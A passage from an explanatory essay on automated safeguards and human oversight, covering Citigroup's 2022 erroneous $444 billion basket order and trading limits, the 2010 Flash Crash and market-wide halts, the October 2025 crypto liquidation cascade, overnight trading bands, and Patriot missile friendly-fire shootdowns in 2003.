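A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. A soft block meant to catch baskets worth more than $100 million did trip, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the system could not find the basket's value. That message was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the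 soundness of banks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click.

| Control | Relied on a person's attention? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings | Yes | The trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | No | They stopped $248 billion |
| Rejections by the trading algorithm's system | No | They stopped $7 billion |
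| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | They halted orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Yes | The desk on duty did not escalate them |
| Risk screen | Yes | The trader saw a wrong position at 09:07 and cancelled at 09:10 |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The monitoring desk on duty was covering for absent colleagues. Its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, e-mailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

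The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, and the warnings stopped none of it. But the protection was partly luck, because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. Less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm had traded when the order was cancelled. If the algorithm had been designed to sell at once, the remaining controls would have had much less time to work.

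A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The bank added the same block in London eleven days after the error. The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, and the PRA's share was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised it.

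The trader had reason to treat the pop-up as routine. After a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader had told the bank that pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately. Operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine had also learned to treat its warnings as routine.

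The PRA also describes a fault at Citigroup that closely resembled Knight's. In January 2021 staff asked for some checks to be removed from the bank's order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's check for duplicate child orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and by 14:45 Citigroup's staff had stopped the router by hand, after 1,066,493 orders. At that rate, the fault had lasted about half an hour and had started some 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect the fault because it relied on notifications from the check that was switched off.

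### Who sets the thresholds

American brokers choose their own thresholds, which the rule requires to be appropriate. The rule also requires them to keep direct and exclusive control of their checks, so they cannot let a trading venue, such as an exchange, set limits for them. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that do this.

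A threshold has to separate errors from genuine orders, which is easy when the error is enormous. The $444 billion basket was more than 7,600 times what the trader intended and 111 times the $4 billion New York limit, so even a very generous limit would have caught it. But if the trader had typed one extra zero and ordered $580 million of shares, the New York limit would have let the order through. A hard limit of $500 million would catch that mistake, but it could also block genuine orders. The client's trade that morning gave Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion, and if the bank had tried to hedge it all with one basket, a $500 million limit would have stopped the hedge. A 1% move in the market while staff cleared the order could then have cost over $10 million.

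Firms handle this with hard blocks for absurd orders and soft blocks for doubtful ones. This works only if traders receive few enough soft warnings to read them. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor review the reasons separately.

Thresholds also tend to rise over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved 5% from where an order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, the bank raised that limit to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, because the old limit would have caused many false trips, but nobody reviewed the change until after the error of May 2022. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders that day. Traders notice a tight limit as soon as it blocks a good order, but a loose one can go unnoticed until an accident. FINRA suggests that firms set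 temporary increases to expire and check that they do.

Traders changed a size limit on another Citigroup system, which produced automated quotes, about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed permission, so this looks more like poor management than an attempt to evade the control.

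Recent cases show that some firms still set limits too loosely to be useful. In 2026 TD Securities settled charges brought by the exchange Nasdaq Texas, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The charges covered failings from November 2021 to April 2026, mostly at Cowen, a broker that TD Securities had absorbed. One check compared an order's size with the stock's average daily trading volume. The firm had set the threshold at 500%, so an order for four times that volume would have passed. It later cut the threshold to 30%, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. In 2023 Cowen had told four regulatory bodies that it had fixed such problems or was fixing them, but it had not.

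The problem extends beyond America. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding unintended positions and monitoring gaps that had gone undetected.

Competition has not made trading firms abandon automatic limits. Every US broker with direct access to an exchange must have them, so no broker can legally gain speed by removing them, and firms risk their own money if the limits fail. The rules are much less effective at keeping the limits tight. TD Securities was fined $85,000, or $225,000 including a related case, which is unlikely to worry a large broker. It is hard to tell from the enforcement cases whether firms loosen their limits to win business or neglect them, though at Citigroup neglect explains most of what the regulators found.

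## The 2010 Flash Crash, trading halts and cancelled trades

A trading firm's internal limits can stop its own bad orders, but a market can crash even when every firm's software is working as intended. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. No single firm could have stopped the fall, and the people supervising the market had no time to intervene. Exchanges and regulators responded with automatic pauses that apply to every trading venue at once, and with clearer rules on which trades to cancel afterwards.

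### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, jointly reconstructed the day's events. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) twelve days after the crash and a final report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarised the final report at length.

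The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

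High-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon sold again, increasingly to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program would aim to sell about 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency firms then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them. The company had limited the program's selling in advance, but it tied the limit to trading volume, which was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb.

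In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted the E-mini for five seconds. The check, called stop logic, pauses trading when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level) and push the price more than six index points away. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The price steadied when trading resumed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

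Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. The five-second pause mainly gave other programs time to post buy orders before more selling used up the few remaining buy orders. One crash is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, since a 5% fall might have attracted buyers anyway. But the timing fits closely, and prices rose even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

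### Shares for a cent

The futures market was already recovering when individual shares collapsed. Many market makers had software that automatically stopped trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was going on. At about 2:45, much of this software stopped trading at the same time.

The staff then had to decide whether to switch automated trading back on. They asked whether the prices were a data error, whether they were near their risk limits, and whether something terrible had happened that they had not heard about. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only a few stocks. A significant number left the market altogether.

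Not trading is safe for a single firm, but it was dangerous for the market as a whole because sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors. Exchanges required market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and firms that did not want to trade met this rule with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. When the real buyers had gone, only the stub quotes remained, and shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, which had been worth about $40, traded at one cent.

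NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a volatile stock, but other exchanges did not have to slow down with it. Some traders thought the slowdown made matters worse by diverting orders to venues with even fewer buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to gather. The CFTC and SEC left the question open in their preliminary report.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. About 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share.

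### The dispute over causes

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected to the attention paid to the fund's program. It said the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. Both companies had reputations to protect, but the staff report's figures support them on one point, that fast selling cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes of decline, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in about six minutes of recovery, or 6,700 a minute.

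Other figures support the staff's account. During the decline, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap. Without the program, buying and selling might have roughly balanced, although perhaps fewer buyers would have come forward if the price had not been falling. On balance, the program seems to have added heavy selling pressure to a market that had already lost more than half its waiting buyers.

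Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each trade, and concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. The firms were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it uses up scarce buy orders. In the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues instead emphasized that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This is arguably more worrying than a malfunction, because testing each program for faults would not have revealed the danger.

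The division of trading across several venues may also have contributed to the crash. Arbitrageurs normally keep a share's price similar across venues by buying where it is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, leaving a large seller with only the buyers on one venue. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash.

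In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. His plea does not settle what caused the crash, because he had switched his program off about five minutes before the low point and had used similar tactics on many days when the market did not crash.

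### Price bands and market-wide halts

The market-wide trading halts that the United States introduced after the crash of October 1987 did not trigger during the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its worst, short of the lowest threshold of 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

The SEC and the exchanges quickly added a circuit breaker for individual stocks, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It reacted only after a trade had happened, so one bad trade could set it off. In June 2010, a few mistaken trades at about twice the going price caused the first halt, in shares of the Washington Post Company. From 2013 the exchanges replaced this breaker with limit up-limit down, a system of price bands meant to prevent such trades.

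Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40.00 over the past five minutes.

1. The band for large companies is normally 5% on either side, so no US exchange should execute a trade below $38.00 or above $42.00. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares, and for large companies they double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
2. A wave of selling brings the lowest offer down to $38.00. The stock enters a "limit state", in which shares can still trade at $38.00 but no lower.
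3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38.00 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
4. If not, the exchange that lists the company must pause the stock for five minutes, and every other US venue has to stop trading it too.
5. The listing exchange collects orders during the pause and reopens with an auction at a single price. If it cannot match buyers and sellers within a set range, it extends the pause and widens the range.

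The bands move with the price, so if the five-minute average slips to $39.00, they shift to $37.05 and $40.95. A share can therefore lose half its value over a day without a pause if it falls smoothly. The bands are designed to stop sudden gaps, not to protect investors from bad news.

The thresholds for market-wide halts are based on the S&P 500's close the previous day and stay fixed during the day. If the index closed at 5,000, a fall of 7%, to 4,650, stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13%, to 4,350, stops it for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20%, to 4,000, ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds stop applying at 3:25 p.m., shortly before the close.

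The length of a pause largely determines who can use it. In five seconds, or in the 15 seconds of a limit state, programs can revise their orders and an alert trader might press a button. In five minutes, a market maker's staff can check their data and decide whether to resume quoting, roughly what they needed to do at 2:45 on the day of the Flash Crash. In 15 minutes, a fund manager can read the news, call clients and arrange to borrow money instead of selling shares. By the time the market reopens, people have had a chance to change the instructions their programs follow, though nobody approves individual trades.

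### What cancelling trades can and cannot repair

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade at least 60% away from its 2:40 price. They could take their time over this because buyers and sellers did not exchange shares and money until three days after a trade. (They now do so after one.)

The cut-off had odd results. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. An investor whose stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $15 got the shares back from the exchange. An investor whose order sold 100 shares at $17 had to accept the trade, and was left with $1,700 for shares worth about $4,000 a few minutes later.

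Cancelling trades could also cause losses for traders who had helped by buying during the crash. Suppose a trader bought 100 shares at $15 when nobody else would, then sold them at $30 as the price recovered, for a profit of $1,500. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes 100 shares. Buying them at $40 turns the profit into a loss of $1,000. Firms told the regulators that fear of such losses was one factor in their decision whether to keep trading that afternoon. Generous cancellation rules can therefore make the next crash worse, especially if nobody knows the cut-off in advance.

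In September 2010, the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. A trade in a single share priced between $25 and $50 had to be at least 5% away from the going price before an exchange could cancel it, and the threshold rose to 30% when the same event affected more than 20 stocks. When Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks involved, and Knight had to keep the rest of its unwanted positions.

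Price bands have since largely replaced the cancellation of mistaken trades. Since October 2022, a trade made inside the bands during regular hours generally stands, even if it was a mistake. Exchanges can still cancel trades where no band applied, as in an opening auction, or where a technical fault let a trade through outside the bands. Investors know sooner whether a trade will stand, but someone who panics and sells at 4% below the going price cannot undo the sale. Neither the old rules nor the new ones could reverse what people did elsewhere because of a false price, such as selling a different share to raise cash.

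### How the halts have performed

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders can profit from any gap. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not yet opened or were themselves paused, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth, and many stopped quoting prices. One Vanguard fund of consumer-goods companies fell 32% while its holdings fell about 9%. Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses kept traders from holding related prices in line. The exchanges later changed how paused stocks reopen.

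China's rule for market-wide trading halts lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day, with about six minutes of trading between them. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching the second within about two minutes of reopening, and trading lasted about 15 minutes in total that day. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The index rose 2% the next day, then fell 5% on the following Monday, so removing the halts did not end the sell-off.

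The American market-wide halt had its first real test under the current thresholds in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 7% threshold tripped four times:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The halts were not meant to reverse the falls, since the pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth less. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never fell by as much as 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, though its members were partly judging their own system.

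In January 2023, NYSE's computers skipped the opening auction in about 250 stocks, which the exchange blamed on a manual error in the set-up of its backup systems. Shares of some very large companies jumped or fell by 10% or more in the first moments of trading. The price bands then triggered pauses in dozens of stocks, and the exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades. The bands are weakest at the opening because they normally take the auction price as their starting point.

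Trading halts were tested most often in South Korea in 2026. The country's halts start at a fall of 8% and last 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A separate measure, called a sidecar, temporarily restricts only program trading. The main index, the KOSPI, triggered the halt on 28 and 29 July. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counts at least eight such halts that year by then. Both of the country's share markets halted again on 15 October, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026). Investors were worried about conflict in the Middle East and spending on AI, and a 20-minute halt could not resolve either concern. Halts that happen this often may still be useful, but they are no longer reserved for emergencies.

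In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee that runs the American price bands found no need to adjust them. The plan is the exchanges' own, so this finding is informed but not independent.

### The magnet effect

A trading halt could make a crash more likely if traders rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. Someone who must raise cash today, and sees the index down 5% with a halt due at 7%, may sell immediately for fear of being locked in. Those sales push the index closer to the threshold, which gives other traders more reason to sell.

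Subrahmanyam made this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market with a trading halt and found that volatility rises as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Both papers are theoretical, and how strongly their results apply to a real market depends on how many traders cannot delay their trades.

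China in 2016 looks like the clearest real example. Its thresholds for halting trading were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who missed the chance to sell before the first halt had good reason to sell the moment trading resumed. But there were other pressures on the market, as a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire and the currency was weakening. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of hurried trading before the NYSE halt of 27 October 1997, but that evidence also comes from a single day.

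Studies of individual stocks offer more data, but their results conflict. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange moved faster as they neared their daily limits, a pattern called the magnet effect. The effect was strong near the upper limit and weak near the lower one, which does not fit well with a theory about panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that hits its limit goes into a short auction instead of being stuck there.

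The working group on March 2020 also found no significant effect in the United States. This is weaker evidence than four halts might suggest, because traders had a long time to sell before the halt on only one of the four days, 18 March. The index passed the threshold almost as soon as the market opened on 16 March, and within about five minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March.

The effect is hard to measure because an index that reaches −7% must have been falling just beforehand. Researchers have to compare that fall with equally steep ones that had no threshold nearby, and these are rare. The evidence is more useful for designing halts than for deciding whether to have them. Thresholds close together are risky, as are halts that leave people unsure when they can trade again.

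### A crash with no common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell from above $122,000 to below $105,000, and exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. A smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest exchange, much as Accenture's shares had fallen to a cent in 2010.

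Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, which never expire and which customers can buy largely on credit. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains what happens when the price falls. A customer puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of a coin, so a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. The exchange's software therefore sells the position at a fall of 9%, while $100 is left. If the price drops 12% before the software can sell, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. An insurance fund covers such shortfalls until it runs out. After that, in a step called auto-deleveraging, the software closes the positions of customers who had bet correctly and uses some of their profit to cover the rest.

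On the exchange Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than was needed to cover the losses. These closures are irreversible, so Hyperliquid could not cancel selected trades afterwards, as American exchanges agreed to do on the evening of the Flash Crash. Clearing houses, which do a similar job in older futures markets, generally leave such decisions to people and settle disputes in court.

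It is natural to suppose that forced sales drove the price down, which forced more sales, and that a halt would have broken the chain. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested the first half of this on Hyperliquid, whose records are public. Each dollar of forced selling led to only about 10 to 20 cents more. A chain like that adds up as follows:

*total forced selling = first forced sales ÷ (1 − further sales per dollar)*

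If each dollar of forced sales triggers another 10 cents of sales, the total is 1.11 times the first sales. At 20 cents it is 1.25 times, so the chain reaction added at most about a quarter. The increase was limited partly because Hyperliquid's automatic backstop took more than 63% of the forced sales directly. Trading continued, and those sales did not go into the order book, where they would have pushed the price down further.

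This weakens the case that a halt would have prevented the crash, but the measurement covers only one exchange, not Binance, where ATOM collapsed. Garcia Seuma also found that trading became much more expensive as buyers and sellers withdrew. A pause can ease that problem, as it probably did in 2010. A pause would also have let customers add to their deposits before the software sold their positions. Nearly nine-tenths of the forced selling came within half an hour of the steepest fall, too soon for many customers to have reacted.

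An exchange that paused alone would have left its customers unable to trade there while prices kept falling elsewhere, and some would have moved to a rival afterwards. NYSE had faced a milder version of this problem in 2010, when it slowed trading and its competitors did not. American stock exchanges can keep their halts partly because all of them must stop together. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes such circuit breakers as one of the safeguards traditional markets built after their own flash crashes.

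US share markets had already closed for the weekend when the tariff announcement came. By Monday the president had softened his tone, and the S&P 500 rose about 1.6%. The weekend closure, not a circuit breaker, gave investors in shares more than two days to think.

### Nearly 24-hour share trading

Five American exchanges gave up part of that calendar on Sunday 6 December 2026, when they began trading overnight, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). They open at 9 p.m. and run until 8 p.m. the next day, then close for an hour for maintenance. They still close at weekends. The market will therefore be open when news breaks on a Tuesday night, though still closed for news on a Friday evening.

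Private venues already offered overnight trading, which made up 0.8% of all US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With so few buyers and sellers, an order that would barely change the price at noon can move it a long way at 3 a.m.

The daytime bands are based on an average price that takes a steady flow of trades to calculate, so the exchanges have adopted simpler bands for the night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) fixes them for the whole night at 20% below the lower and 20% above the higher of two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. If the $40 share in the earlier example closed at $40 and last traded at $41 in the evening, it could trade between $32.00 and $49.20 until 4 a.m.

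Reaching a band overnight does not trigger a pause. Staff at the listing exchange may halt the stock if they judge it necessary, and it then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. Software makes this decision during the day, when more staff are at work. The overnight staff should have more time to decide because the band blocks the most extreme trades in the meantime. But a share could still fall by nearly 20% without anyone being required to halt trading, causing real losses. The SEC approved these rules as a first step, and the exchanges will use data from the new sessions to propose permanent ones.

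## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

A missile crew cannot undo a hit the way exchanges can cancel some bad trades after the market closes. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in friendly fire, killing the three people aboard the two aircraft. An operator approved the shot at the Tornado. An officer's order led to the shot at the F/A-18, though he may not have known that it would.

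Patriot defends an area against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people watch the radar display. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Patriot's computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

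When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, according to Hawley, the Army psychologist. Crews switched to it during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile arrives so fast, and intercepting it takes so many steps, that a person cannot direct each step. The Army left the war convinced that automatic mode worked.

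Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped in the 1991 Gulf War. One that it missed killed 28 soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes that miss to a timing error that appeared when the computer ran for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the machine.

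The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to begin, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle by itself. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot operates lower in the atmosphere, where friendly jets and enemy missiles can be hard to tell apart. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence what the computer did.

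### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen heading straight for them. It indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

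The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those found worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted IFF code that coalition aircraft also used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

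The battery was in semi-automatic mode, according to Scharre, so the computer could not have fired without the operator's approval. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds, perhaps because the two figures are measured from different moments. If the minute is right, the crew lacked information more than time. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. But people who believe a missile is homing in on them have a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that this crew had followed its procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

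Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

### The order to make launchers ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode, which was designed to work without human approval, but put the launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

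On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad. They passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries had moved up to protect advancing troops. Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying the lead aircraft, had named American Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported. The shootdown happened as follows:

1. An early warning aircraft tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but listed them as unknown and did not match them to that report.
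2. Patriot reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. No such missile existed.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready".
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired within seconds.
5. The interceptor hit White's jet and killed him.

Hawley says that the tactical director meant the order only as preparation, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would fire by themselves. On this account, he did not realise he was giving the final approval, and the order had an effect he did not intend, as Knight Capital's reused flag did. Central Command's investigation, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, instead describes staff who "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds more like a deliberate shot. If so, the director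 knew he was giving the final approval but accepted the computer's report. On either account he did not check the report. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that he had not examined the track before giving the order.

The sources also disagree about the false missile. CNA says Patriot misclassified White's jet, while Hawley says radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all believed they were dealing with an Iraqi missile. If the radars were interfering with each other, the same fault could have misled both batteries,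 which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It reported that nine ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for every missile. At that ratio, even a system that seldom mistakes an aircraft for a missile can produce mostly false alarms.

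Suppose, purely for illustration, that the batteries detect every real missile but also misread one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile:

*false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41*

*share of alarms that are false = 41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 82%*

| Assumed error rate per flight | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
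| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

The count of nine leaves out six Iraqi missiles that the batteries did not engage because of where the missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including these six lowers the 82% to 73%.

The Defense Science Board noted that about 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. Patriot fired at only two friendly aircraft, so either the real error rate was well below one in 1,000 or crews rejected most of the false alarms. False alarms did occur. A CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database described operators who saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real.

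A crew may be right to fire even if 82% of alarms are false. If every shot at a false alarm destroyed a jet with two people aboard, firing at all 50 alarms would kill 82 people and stop nine missiles. That would save lives overall only if the missiles would otherwise kill more than nine people each on average. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28, and in 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads, so the crews' readiness to shoot was defensible.

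But crews could do better than either extreme with a quick check that caught most false alarms. Coalition forces had two, IFF and the early warning aircraft's radar picture. IFF failed in the Tornado's case, and nobody connected the radar picture to the decision to fire on White.

The calculation also shows why the Army wanted automatic fire. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, the same 41 false alarms would have been about 4% of the total, and operators who stopped to question each alarm could have let real missiles through. Hawley still supports a high level of automation for mass attacks, because people who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed. He adds that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

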